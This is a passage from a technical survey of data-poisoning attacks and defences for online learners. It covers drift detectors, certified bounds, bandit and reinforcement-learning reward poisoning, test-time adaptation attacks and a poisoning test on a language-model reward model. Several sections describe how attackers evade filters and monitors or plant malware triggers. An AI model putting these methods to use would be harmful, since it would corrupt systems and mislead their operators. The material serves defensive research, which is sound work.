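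The results largely followed the theory. The length limit was a weak defense, the centroid filter showed all three regimes, and the Slab filter showed them on IMDB but was a strong defense on the other tasks. An attack designed for fixed datasets was mostly ineffective. In the later version, the final model's error rate stayed low in the hard regime. In the easy regime, it was high with loose thresholds but moderate with strict ones because, according to the theory, strict thresholds slow the attack. Wang and colleagues checked this explanation by raising the step size from 0.05 for Breast Cancer and 0.01 for the other tasks to 1 for all of them. The attacker then got close to its target in the easy regime even with strict thresholds, but still failed in the hard regime.

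The later version added tests under the fully-online objective. The attacker held a random 10% of the positions in the stream, or 20% in a harsher test. At 20%, errors were frequent under the length limit and rare under the Slab filter. The centroid filter was in between, and typically kept the error rate below the attacker's share of the stream. At both shares, Breast Cancer was the hardest task to attack and IMDB the easiest.

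Two artificial problems show how much the task can matter. In the easier one, the learner has a single weight and every honest example gives it the same information. Each poisoned example can only briefly undo what the learner has learned, so the attacker causes at most about one error on honest data per poisoned example.

The harder problem has 10,000 features, and each honest example involves just one of them, chosen at random. An honest example corrects one weight by about 0.5. A poisoned example of the same length can lower 1,000 weights at once, each by at least 0.0158, for a total of at least 15.8. With one poisoned example after every ten honest ones, the attacker lowers the weights faster than honest data can raise them. Wang and colleagues proved that, with probability above 99%, the learner misclassifies at least half of a million honest examples, or at least five per poisoned example.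 The attack achieves this even though the poisoned examples meet the same length limit as the honest ones.

The difference resembles the one between common and rare words in the section on positions.

### The honest examples that filters reject

A stricter threshold also discards more clean data. When Wang and colleagues applied each filter to the whole stream, accuracy was low at very strict thresholds because the learner had lost most of its clean examples. Accuracy was usually highest at moderate thresholds and fell again at loose ones, as more poison got through. With the Slab filter, accuracy depended less on the threshold and stayed high on most tasks as the threshold loosened.

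A strict filter can increase the attacker's share of the training data by rejecting honest examples. If an attacker supplies 10% of the stream, and the filter passes all of the attacker's examples but only half of the honest ones, the attacker's share of the training data rises to 18%.

*Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning* (Seetharaman et al., 2021) proposes a defence that can help against poison that passes a filter. The learner finds the examples with the most influence on the model and reduces their influence. It uses an influence function, which estimates how much the model's loss on other data would change if one training example counted slightly more. This can catch an example that looks normal but would move the model unusually far. It could also weaken some clean examples, because a legitimate message of a rare kind can be as influential as a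 poisoned one.

Another reason for caution is that the classic influence function assumes the learner has already minimised its training loss, the same assumption that makes the shortcut for fixed datasets fail on a stream. Limiting each example's influence also does not limit the total. In the one-weight example above, each poisoned example closed only 2–4% of the remaining gap, yet together they reversed the model. Limiting the total requires a different kind of argument, such as the certificates that Bose and colleagues compute for attackers who adapt.

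### When honest data changes too

All four filters rely on honest data keeping its original distribution. If that distribution changes, a filter fitted to old data may reject the examples the learner most needs. In the 100-feature example, suppose one class centre moves from 1 to 2.5 along the line between the centres. A Slab filter that still accepts only positions between 0 and 2 would reject 84% of that class.

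The defender could keep recomputing the centre from recently accepted examples, but then the attacker can influence it. If 10% of the accepted examples are poison placed at the edge of the band nearest the origin, they shift the centre about 0.11 towards the origin. The band then includes the origin, and the filter moves from the hard regime to the easy one. The attack would then be possible but slow, since only very short inputs can help it.

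Concept drift is a change in the data's distribution. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes virtual drift, where the inputs change, from real drift, where the relation between inputs and labels changes. For a spam filter, a new style of newsletter would be virtual drift. Real drift would occur if users began to want messages they used to report. A detector can find virtual drift from the inputs alone, but it normally needs labels to find real drift. Those labels may come from the attacker, who can poison them to imitate real drift.

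Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, argued that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish real changes in the data from poisoning. The detectors measure how far new data, or the learner's errors on it, depart from the past, but do not measure what the new examples contain. In a common design, a first warning makes the system store recent examples, and a full alarm makes it replace the model with one trained on them. An attacker who sends a coherent cluster of false examples could therefore make the learner replace a good model with one trained on poisoned data. Scattered poisoned examples are less likely to set off an alarm, but can slow the learner's adaptation to a real change.

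A filter that treated all new data as an attack would stop the learner from adapting. Korycki and Krawczyk trained a neural network to reconstruct normal data, with adjustments that reduce the effect of corrupted examples, and used its reconstruction errors to detect drift. They assume that genuine drift becomes steadily more common in the stream, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of it. They report that their detector was robust in tests. However, an attacker who increased the poison slowly and never stopped would break their assumption.

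*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* studies learners that penalise large moves away from their previous model. It proves that, in some problems, no such learner can guarantee convergence if the attacker shifts the data in a fixed share of all tasks, because those shifts are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. Even when attacks are rare, a sudden large update may come from either a poisoned task or an honest task that corrects earlier poisoning. The paper's check for rare attacks therefore compares the last two updates in a way that cancels the effect of all earlier tasks.

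Recent experiments give little reason to trust a drift alarm as a sign of poisoning. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned a stream of network traffic from household and other connected devices. With one type of decision tree, a standard drift detector raised 13 alarms on clean data and 13 when 40% of the labels were false. With an ensemble of trees, it raised none on clean data and 15 with the same poison. The single tree's accuracy was 94.2% with and without the poison, and its scores match those of a classifier that gives every input the more common label. It may have learned too little for the poison to affect it.

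Nwokoye and colleagues also tested a form of adversarial training that adds to each batch an extra example made with the attack's own method. Against flipped labels, this defence is of little practical use because it worked only when every label was wrong. It cut another ensemble's accuracy on unpoisoned data from 93.6% to 11.2%. When the attacker had flipped every label, accuracy was 90.6%, probably because flipping a false label again restores the true one.

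Drift detection can even help poison enter the training set. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a malware classifier whose owner retrains it on the samples that have drifted most. One of their detectors, CADE, measures the distance to each class centre in a space learned by a neural network. The centroid filter would reject the most distant samples, but this system selects them for training. The attacker adds a hidden trigger to harmless programs. Reviewers correctly label these programs as harmless, and the most unusual ones enter the training set. The attacker's aim is for the retrained classifier to treat malware with the same trigger as harmless. The experiments favour the attacker by assuming that every newly added sample is poisoned.

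The attacker's two aims conflict, however. The poisoned programs must look unusual enough for the system to select them, but the later malware must look ordinary enough to escape inspection. A person examines the most drifted samples, 500 in most of the tests. Yang and colleagues found that a trigger that worked against the classifier sometimes did not work well against the drift detector.

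## Can a limit on the damage be proved against an attacker who adapts?

A certificate is a proved upper limit on the damage that any attacker can do under stated constraints. Many certificates exist for learners trained on fixed datasets, but Bose and colleagues point out that these assume a static attacker, who finishes altering the data before training starts.

That assumption matters most when training involves chance. If a learner is deterministic, a certificate that covers every stream differing from the honest one in at most $K$ places also covers an adaptive attacker, because whatever the attacker sends is one of those streams. But some guarantees average over random events, such as noise that the learner adds. They assume that the attacker chose the poison without knowing the outcomes of those events, whereas an attacker on a stream sees each outcome before it acts.

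### How far can poison drag a moving centre?

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) gives an early limit that does cover adaptive attackers. The learner monitors network traffic for attacks. It keeps a running average of normal traffic, called the centre, and raises an alarm for any request that lies more than a fixed radius away. It trains on every request it accepts, so it can follow changes in normal traffic. The attacker has an exploit outside the radius and wants to drag the centre towards it until the learner accepts the exploit.

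In the simplest version, an accepted example $x$ moves the centre from $c$ to $c+(x-c)/n$, where $n$ is the effective number of examples in the detector's memory. This update is online gradient descent on half the squared distance between $x$ and $c$, with a step size of $1/n$. The best poison lies at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit, and moves the centre by $1/n$ of the region's radius.

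If the attacker supplies all the traffic and the detector's memory is fixed, $i$ examples move the centre by $i/n$ radii, so there is no limit on how far it can move. A detector that keeps every example gives each new one less weight, so its centre moves by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii. With $n=1{,}000$, moving the centre three radii takes 3,000 poisoned examples if the memory is fixed and about 19,000 if it grows. But a detector that keeps every example also responds more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the traffic.

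Honest traffic makes the attack much weaker. Suppose each example is poisoned with probability $\varepsilon$, and honest examples average out at the original centre. Once the centre has moved by $D$ radii, a poisoned example pushes it $1/n$ further and an honest one pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)D$, which gives the limit

$$\mathbb{E}[D]\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

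This limit holds however long the attack lasts and however the attacker responds to the detector. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, one with 20% by 0.25, and one with half by a full radius. The limit would be $\varepsilon$ if the accepted region stayed where it started, but the region moves with the centre, so the attacker can send more extreme examples as the attack succeeds.

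To reach an exploit 1.5 radii from the original centre, the attacker must shift the centre by half a radius, which requires at least a third of the traffic. (The paper prints its condition for failure with the inequality reversed.) The centre can randomly move past its average position, but these fluctuations shrink as $n$ grows. In a simulation with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $n=100{,}000$, the centre stayed close to the predicted path for 500,000 examples.

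The calculation assumes that the detector always accepts honest examples. In practice, it rejects some of them once the centre has moved, and the attacker's share of the training data rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that returns the detector to a safe state if it rejects more than a fraction $\alpha$ of honest traffic. The limit becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[D]\le\frac{\varepsilon+\alpha(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)},$$

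which is 0.063 radii for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.01$. The operator has to know how many of the rejected requests were honest, which may require someone to inspect them.

A small shift can still be enough if the exploit resembles normal traffic. In an earlier version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) trained a detector on 250 real web requests and attacked it with 20 kinds of exploit. An attacker with full control of the traffic never had to replace more than 35% of the training requests to get an exploit accepted. The centre moved about half as fast as $i/n$ predicts, so no exploit needed a shift of much more than 0.17 radii. By the formula for limited control, controlling roughly 15% of the traffic would be enough to cause a shift of that size.

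### Turning the attacker's best plan into a linear programme

Bose and colleagues devised a method that applies, in principle, to any update rule. Each example is again poisoned with probability $\varepsilon$. The attacker sees the whole history and can send any example $a$ from the feasible set $\mathcal F$. It tries to maximise the harm $f(\theta)$, averaged over an endless stream.

During a long attack, each pair of a model the learner could hold and an example the attacker could send takes up some share of the steps. Once these shares settle, the learner must arrive at each model as often as it leaves. The average harm and this balance condition are both linear in the shares, so the attacker's best result is the solution of a linear programme. It usually cannot be computed directly, because continuous weights allow infinitely many models.

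Duality offers a way round this. Choose any trial function $\Psi$ that assigns a number to each model, and let $\theta'$ be the model after the next update. Then compute

$$B=\max_{\theta,\;a\in\mathcal F}\Big[f(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\Psi(\theta')]-\Psi(\theta)\Big].$$

No attacker can push the long-run average harm above $B$. The reason is that, at every step,

$$f(\theta_t)\le B+\Psi(\theta_t)-\mathbb{E}[\Psi(\theta_{t+1})].$$

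Adding up these inequalities over the stream cancels every value of $\Psi$ except the first and the last, and their effect on the average shrinks to zero as the stream gets longer. A good trial function measures how much future harm a model makes possible. The limit therefore holds for attackers who plan ahead, including those who do little harm now so that they can do more later.

A bad trial function still gives a valid limit, but one that is too high to be useful. With $\Psi=0$, for example, $B$ is the harm done by the worst possible model. Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions, which keep the calculation manageable for simple learners.

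### A worked example with one number

Suppose a learner estimates an average with the update $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta(z_t-\theta_t)$. Honest values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker controls each value with probability 0.05 and can set the values it controls to anything between $-10$ and 10. The harm is the squared error, $\theta^2$.

If the attacker always sends 10, the incoming values average $0.05\times10=0.5$, so the estimate settles at 0.5 on average. The step size affects only how quickly the estimate gets there and how much it fluctuates.

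To find a certificate, try $\Psi(\theta)=A\theta^2$. The worst example for the learner is 10 when $\theta$ is positive and $-10$ when it is negative, so $B$ is the largest value over all $\theta$ of

$$-\big(A(2\eta-\eta^2)-1\big)\theta^2+A\eta(1-\eta)\,|\theta|+5.95\,A\eta^2,$$

where 5.95 is the average squared size of the incoming values. Choosing the $A$ that makes $B$ smallest gives these limits:

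| Step size | Average squared error if the attacker always sends 10 | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.253 | 0.256 |
| 0.01 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

With small steps, the certificate nearly equals the damage done by the simple attack. The gap widens with larger steps, partly because adapting helps the attacker. Always sending 10 is the best attack if the values must be chosen in advance. An attacker who watches the estimate can do more damage by sending 10 when it is above zero and $-10$ when it is below, which exploits chance movements in both directions. A limit proved only for values chosen in advance would therefore be too low.

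Regularisation of strength 1 halves the attacker's effect, and the estimate settles at 0.25. It also halves any honest signal, so if the honest values averaged 4, the regularised estimate would settle at 2 even with no attacker.

### Adding noise to the updates

Bose and colleagues also propose adding random noise to each update as a defence. They tried it on estimates of 20 numbers at once, using ten randomly drawn data distributions to choose the noise and another 50 to test it. They report that learners with noise did significantly better under attack than a learner without it.

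Their theorem does not explain this result. Noise with covariance $S$ adds $\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(AS)$ to the certificate, where $A$ is now a matrix. The limit is finite only if $A$ is positive, so noise can only raise it. Bose and colleagues choose the noise by minimising a score that also rises with $S$, so the best choice should be no noise.

A direct argument leads to the same conclusion. The update is linear, so noise adds an independent random error to the estimate. An attacker who sees every example and every model can work out what the noise was, subtract it, and attack as if there were no noise. Noise might help a learner with a nonlinear update, but the theorem and the experiment both concern a linear one.

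### Choosing a learner by its certificate

The certificate can also guide the choice of step size and regularisation. Bose and colleagues score each combination of settings by adding the loss without an attack to $\kappa$ times the certificate, where $\kappa$ sets the importance of robustness, and pick a combination with a low score. An online learner does not know its data in advance, so they average the score over similar tasks. For example, to tune a learner that will tell handwritten 1s from 7s, they use pairs such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8.

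The classifiers were linear and used the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta\cdot x)$, with a regulariser. A pretrained network turned each image into features, which Bose and colleagues compressed to 30 numbers and scaled to a length of at most 1. The hinge loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so a certificate of 0.3 would mean an average error rate of at most 30%. A certificate above 1 does not limit the error rate.

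A stronger regulariser puts a tighter limit on how far poison can shift the average weights. Each update multiplies the weights by $1-\eta r$ and adds a vector of length at most $\eta$. In the long run, poison can therefore contribute a vector of length at most $\varepsilon/r$ to the average weights. With 5% poison, this limit is 0.83 for the strongest regulariser tested, $r=0.06$, and 16.7 for the weakest, $r=0.003$.

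The full certificate is harder to derive because, with the hinge loss, the learner does not update on examples it already classifies correctly by a wide margin. Bose and colleagues treat poisoned examples that cause an update separately from those that don't. For honest examples, they replace the yes-or-no choice of whether to update with a fraction between 0 and 1. This makes the problem convex, but it also allows behaviour that no real learner could show, so the limit may be higher than necessary.

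Bose and colleagues computed certificates for poisoning rates from 1% to 5% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The simple attacks described earlier always did less damage than the certified limits. Their paper plots both but doesn't report the size of the gap, which would give only an upper bound on how loose the certificates are.

They ran a similar test on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. The data came from HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A pretrained BERT language model turned each prompt and answer into features, again compressed to 30 numbers, and a linear model learned to predict the rating from them. Badly chosen settings gave high certificates and also left the reward model more vulnerable to the attacks. The certificate was therefore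 useful for comparing settings, even without knowing precisely how loose it was. It covers only the linear model, not BERT or a language model trained on the resulting scores.

### Which attacks can a learner of many tasks resist?

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, published in June 2026, studies a stronger guarantee, that the learner's error shrinks to zero as the number of tasks, $T$, grows. Each task is a whole dataset, and the learners, described earlier, penalise large moves away from their previous model. The paper classifies attacks by how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large the changes are, and whether the changes shift the data in a consistent direction or only add noise around the true values.

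| Poisoned tasks | Size of changes | Shift or noise | Does the error shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all tasks | Limited | Shift | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Grows at least as fast as $T$ | Either | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed number | Any size | Either | Yes, with a check on each update |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Limited | Noise | Yes |

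"Size" here means the average squared change, and "no guarantee possible" means that some problems defeat every learner of this type.

The proof for shifts uses a learner that estimates a single number. The attacker adds the same amount, $\Delta$, to the data in every task. The learner's estimate is always a weighted average of its starting value and the data. A learner that keeps some weight on its starting value never fully corrects an initial error, even without an attack. If that weight shrinks to zero, the estimate ends up wrong by $\Delta$. This result is compatible with the certificates of Bose and colleagues, which limit the error without requiring it to vanish. In the worked example, the error stays at about 0.5 forever.

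Noise is easier to resist because it averages out. Averaging over $T$ tasks divides its variance by at most $T$, so the error vanishes as $T$ grows unless the attacker can increase the variance just as fast. The attacker can still slow learning by concentrating the noise in the directions to which the model is most sensitive. The paper's defence penalises changes in those directions more heavily, so that the most sensitive direction no longer determines the damage. In a test on CIFAR-100 images, this defence reduced the loss of accuracy under such an attack.

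To defend against a fixed number of large attacks, the learner computes a score from its last two updates. If the score is too high, it discards both updates because it can't tell which task was poisoned, so it may also lose an honest one. Attacks small enough to pass the check do limited harm, which later tasks dilute. If $K$ of the $T$ tasks are poisoned and the probability of ever raising a false alarm on honest tasks is $\delta$, the remaining error is proportional to $K^2/(\delta T)$. If the number of poisoned tasks doubles, the learner therefore needs four times as many tasks overall for the same guarantee.

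The check needs a lot of memory because the learner must store $3p^2+2p$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights. The classifier in the CIFAR-100 test had 76,800 weights, not counting any constant terms, so the learner would have to store about 18 billion numbers. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix cuts this to a few hundred thousand, but the proof assumes the full matrices.

In the experiments, the attacker poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, and the check found every attack. The learner trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed network for CIFAR-100, and a small network from scratch for CIFAR-10. The attacks were easy to find, since the CIFAR-100 attacker added 10 to every feature and didn't try to keep the score low. The theorem covers only changes to labels in linear regression, so it doesn't apply to the tests on shifted features.

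### Bursts, changing data and neural networks

The limits of Kloft and Laskov and of Bose and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a random selection of examples. An attacker who can choose when to attack may exceed them. In the worked example with a step size of 0.01, if the attacker sends its 5% share of a 1,000-value stream as one burst of 50, the estimate reaches about 3.9. The squared error then averages about 1.1 over the whole stream, more than three times the certified 0.304. The limit for clipped updates described earlier allows the attacker to choose when to attack, but it is informative only when the attacker changes very few examples.

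A limit on average harm also allows rare but severe harm. An attack could prepare a model to fail suddenly once, doing great damage in one day while barely changing the long-run average.

All three analyses assume that the pattern in the honest data stays fixed, whether that pattern is the centre of normal traffic, the distribution of examples or the true model. If it changes, the learner has to change too, and the proofs then give no way to separate that change from the attacker's influence.

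None of the proofs covers a large neural network that keeps training on the stream. The continual-learning paper leaves such networks to future work, as do Bose and colleagues, whose pretrained networks stayed fixed while a linear model learned on top. Bose and colleagues suggest that AI systems might find better trial functions, since researchers have already used AI to find similar functions that prove physical systems stable. But a certificate also requires a proved maximum over every model the learner could reach and every example the attacker could send. Convex optimisation can supply an upper limit on that maximum for a linear learner with 30 features, but none of these papers has a comparable method for a network with millions of weights, whose response to an example depends on all of them.

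## Do the attacks carry over to other kinds of learner?

Most of the attacks described so far target models that cannot influence which examples arrive next. Many systems that learn after deployment work differently. A recommender chooses which article to show and learns only from the clicks on that article. An image classifier may adapt to unlabeled inputs. A web firewall may learn a list of permitted characters instead of a set of weights. Researchers have attacked all three kinds of system, and some are easier to poison than an ordinary classifier.

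### Bandits

A multi-armed bandit is a learner that repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees a reward only for the arm it chose. A news site might use one to pick an article for each visitor, with a click as the reward. The learner tries every arm at first, then settles on the one that seems best.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who can change each reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to choose a particular inferior arm almost all the time. The attacker knows the learner's algorithm and how noisy the rewards are, but not the average reward of any arm.

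Jun and colleagues' attacker changes rewards only when the learner tries an arm other than the target. It lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. The learner then rarely returns to that arm, so the attacker rarely has to act. If the attacker raised the target arm's rewards instead, a successful attack would require changing the reward in nearly every round.

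One of the two algorithms they attacked, UCB, chooses the arm with the highest average reward plus a bonus for arms it has seldom tried. They proved that, with high probability, it chooses each non-target arm at most

$$2+\frac{9\sigma^2}{m^2}\ln T$$

times in $T$ rounds. Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, and $m$ is an extra margin that the attacker picks. Suppose there are two arms whose average rewards differ by 1, with $\sigma=m=1$. In a million rounds, the learner chooses the better arm at most 126 times. By the same theorem, the attacker's changes add up to less than 500, with 95% probability. In a billion rounds, the limits rise only to 188 choices and a total change of about 680.

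The total amount by which the attacker must alter the rewards therefore grows with the logarithm of time. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced this to the square root of the logarithm and proved a lower bound showing that little further improvement is possible.

A bandit that has learned to avoid an arm stops collecting the unaltered rewards that would correct its mistake. An attacker on a classifier or a clustering model doesn't have this advantage. In the two-cluster test, clean examples kept pulling the centres back, so the attacker had to keep poisoning the data at every step to hold them in place.

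However, Jun and colleagues tested their attack only in small simulations, and they assume an attacker who can change any reward by any amount. The attacker must also intercept the rewards from every user, whereas a dishonest visitor to a news site controls only their own clicks. They argue that this interception could happen in large systems, where one component matches rewards to choices and passes them to another.

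### Reinforcement-learning agents

A bandit's choice affects only the current reward, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's action also affects the situations it will face later. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on such agents. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state. The attacker knows the environment, can read the table at every step, and can change each reward by at most $\Delta$. It wants the agent to take particular actions in particular states.

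They proved that the agent's estimates eventually stay within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the correct values, where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. At worst, the attacker lowers the best action's estimate and raises another's, each by that amount, so if the best action leads by more than $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, the agent still learns the best policy.

Their main example is a corridor with five positions and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent is provably safe in the long run if $\Delta$ is below 0.007, and provably vulnerable if $\Delta$ is above 0.132. The proofs leave open the range in between, but in experiments attacks also succeeded at 0.1.

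The study also measured how much an attacker gains by adapting. A non-adaptive attacker fixes in advance how it will change the reward for each state and action. An adaptive attacker also takes the agent's current table into account. It can therefore lead the agent to the states where it wants to change what the agent learns, while a non-adaptive attacker has to wait for the agent to reach them by itself.

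In the corridor, a hand-designed non-adaptive attack left the agent off target for 9,430 of 100,000 steps, while a hand-designed adaptive attack left it off target for about 30. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the limit $\Delta$ was 0.2 for the first attack and 1 for the second. In a fairer test, both kinds of attacker had a limit of 2 in corridors of 3 to 12 positions. The best non-adaptive attack needed time that grew roughly exponentially with the corridor's length, but the adaptive attacks needed time that grew only linearly. Adapting brought no advantage in the original corridor when the limit was 0.1, because an attacker who can make only tiny changes gains little from watching the learner.

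Zhang and colleagues also trained attackers with TD3, the method used for many of the learned policies described earlier. TD3 alone never achieved all the target actions, probably because random exploration seldom reached the relevant states. It worked much better when it started from the hand-designed attack. On one task in a 10-by-10 grid, the combination needed about 500 steps, half as many as the hand-designed attack alone.

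### Attackers with less knowledge

Other studies relax one of these assumptions at a time. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), the attacker knows the environment but not the agent's algorithm. It needs the agent only to have low regret, meaning that the agent's average reward approaches that of the best policy. The attacker alters the environment to make its target policy the best one, so any low-regret agent will learn that policy.

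To check that a policy is best, the attacker only has to compare it with policies that differ from it in a single state. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means 30 comparisons instead of more than a million. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on how much the attacker can change the rewards, some change will always produce the desired policy. Changing what happens after each action is harder, and sometimes no such change works.

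*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) drops the other assumption. Its attacker has no prior knowledge of the environment and targets agents that use deep neural networks. The attacker also can't obtain future data, because the agent generates it through its own behaviour.

Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and use it to plan. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attacked two such systems by altering the recorded outcomes of some actions in their fine-tuning data. The agents then planned badly and performed substantially worse in simulated control tasks. The altered outcomes stayed close to the model's normal prediction errors and got past the tested defences, though none of these adapted to the attack. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the model's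 original weights. The attacker prepared the poison as a batch, so the study demonstrates an attack on periodic fine-tuning, not on a model that updates after every action.

### When is reward poisoning too expensive?

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* that whether a patient attacker can succeed with little tampering depends on the environment and on how the agent represents it, although attacks on bandits might suggest that it is always possible. They studied agents that describe each state and action by a list of features and estimate rewards as a weighted sum of those features.

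Their test checks whether there are new reward weights that make every target action strictly best without changing the rewards for the target actions. If there are, the attacker needs to alter rewards only when the agent deviates from the target actions. An agent with low regret deviates in a shrinking share of rounds, so the average amount of tampering per round falls towards zero. If no such weights exist, controlling some standard agents takes a total amount of tampering proportional to the length of the stream. The attacker can run the test by solving a convex optimisation problem.

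Suppose a shop is learning whether to charge 1, 2 or 3, and it estimates profit as a straight-line function of the price. Its estimate for 2 is then always the average of its estimates for 1 and 3, so it can't be higher than both. An attacker who wants the shop to settle on a price of 2 therefore fails the test. If the shop kept a separate estimate for each price, as an ordinary bandit does, the attacker could succeed with little tampering by lowering the estimates for 1 and 3.

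This protection does not make the shop's model better. If 2 really were the most profitable price, the same model couldn't learn that either.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested the prediction on standard reinforcement-learning tasks, using a neural network to find features that made each task approximately linear. Tasks predicted to be vulnerable were markedly easier to poison than those predicted to be robust. But the proof applies to the linear approximation, so it does not guarantee that the original task is safe.

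### Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs

A classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly on foggy ones. To reduce this problem, test-time adaptation updates the model on the images it receives in use. Those images have no labels, so the model learns from its own predictions. One simple method, TENT, adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. Many methods also rescale the network's internal features, using their mean and spread in the current batch of images.

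That rescaling lets one user affect another's result without any lasting change to the model. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among 19 honest images, and an attacker adds a twentieth image with a value of 20. The batch now has mean 1 and standard deviation 4.5. Rescaling then turns an honest image's value of 2 into 0.22, and a value of 0.5 into a slightly negative number.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) exploits this effect. The attacker knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch. By controlling 5% of a batch, it made the model give one chosen image a chosen wrong label in more than 92% of attempts on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. In most experiments, the attacker ignored how the batch would change the model's trainable weights. The result is therefore stronger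 evidence about the risk of sharing a batch with an attacker than about poisoning a learner over time.

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) assumes an attacker with less control, who can't choose where the poisoned images fall in the stream. The attack still reduced accuracy significantly when poisoned images made up a small share of the stream.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that such studies overstate the danger. Adaptation usually takes place on a company's servers, where an outsider can't read the current weights or other people's images. Their attacker knows only the original model, which may be public, and the responses to images the attacker submits. The next table gives error rates on benign images from CIFAR10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, for five of the seven adaptation methods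 they tested. "Adapted 2023 attack" means Wu and colleagues' method, changed to work within these limits.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Adapted 2023 attack | Su and colleagues' high-uncertainty attack | Su and colleagues' confident-error attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 72.4% | 52.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
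| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 19.1% |
| Average of all seven | 18.3% | 20.1% | 36.3% | 35.6% |

Without its privileged access, the 2023 attack raised the average error by less than two percentage points, but new attacks designed for the restricted setting roughly doubled the average error. Average error isn't directly comparable with the 92% above, which is the success rate against one chosen image.

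Su and colleagues' attacker makes up for the missing weights by training a copy of the model to imitate the responses it receives. It makes up for the missing images by keeping its poison similar to unpoisoned images in the network's internal features, so that the harm carries over to other users. The similarity requirement mattered more than the copy. On three of the methods, the confident-error attack caused an average error of 45.5% with the live model and 42.0% with the copy, but only 20.0% with the copy when the similarity requirement was removed.

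The high-uncertainty attack uses images that the model is uncertain about, because these cause large updates. A learner can block many of these images by ignoring uncertain predictions, so the other attack makes the model confident in wrong predictions.

Poisoning barely affected CoTTA and ROID, which average the adapting model's weights with earlier or original weights. This fits Wang and Chaudhuri's conjecture about averaging, but both methods have other safeguards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

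Turning adaptation off would not necessarily be safer. Without adaptation, the CIFAR10-C model had an error rate of 43.8%, higher than the average under either new attack. On ImageNet-C, the high-uncertainty attack removed most of the benefit of adaptation, but TENT's error rate was still 78.0%, compared with 82.1% for the unadapted model.

An attacker can also do harm without altering any images. In Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), *R.I.P*, the attacker sends ordinary images whose correct labels it knows, keeps those from one class that the model misclassifies, and sends them again. The model uses its own wrong predictions as labels and becomes more confident in them. It then misclassifies more images from that class, which the attacker can also resend. Eventually the model may stop predicting the class. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, the adaptation method or other users' images.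 Hoang and colleagues report that many recent methods were vulnerable.

Hoang and colleagues traced the collapse partly to data augmentation, in which the learner also trains on randomly altered copies of each image. In their simplified model, the collapse occurred only when the attacker repeated the errors and the learner used augmentation. Su and colleagues, by contrast, list augmentation among the promising defences. Both could be right, because random alterations can spoil carefully computed pixel changes but also produce more copies of ordinary images that the model has mislabelled. In Hoang and colleagues' simulation, updating the averaged model more slowly reduced the harm.

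More recent work tries to make the harm less visible. Nguyen (2026) notes in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* that forcing some images towards one label also pushes similar benign images towards it, so that label becomes suspiciously common. Nguyen's attack affects only images that carry a trigger pattern and keeps the overall mix of predictions close to normal. A monitor that counts labels would therefore be less likely to detect it.

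### Firewalls that learn from live traffic

A web firewall can block known attacks, or it can learn what normal requests look like and block everything else. *WAPP* (2026) studies the second kind. The system learns a rule for each field on a website, such as the length and characters that a username may have. It trains on live requests, including any malicious ones that got past the existing firewall.

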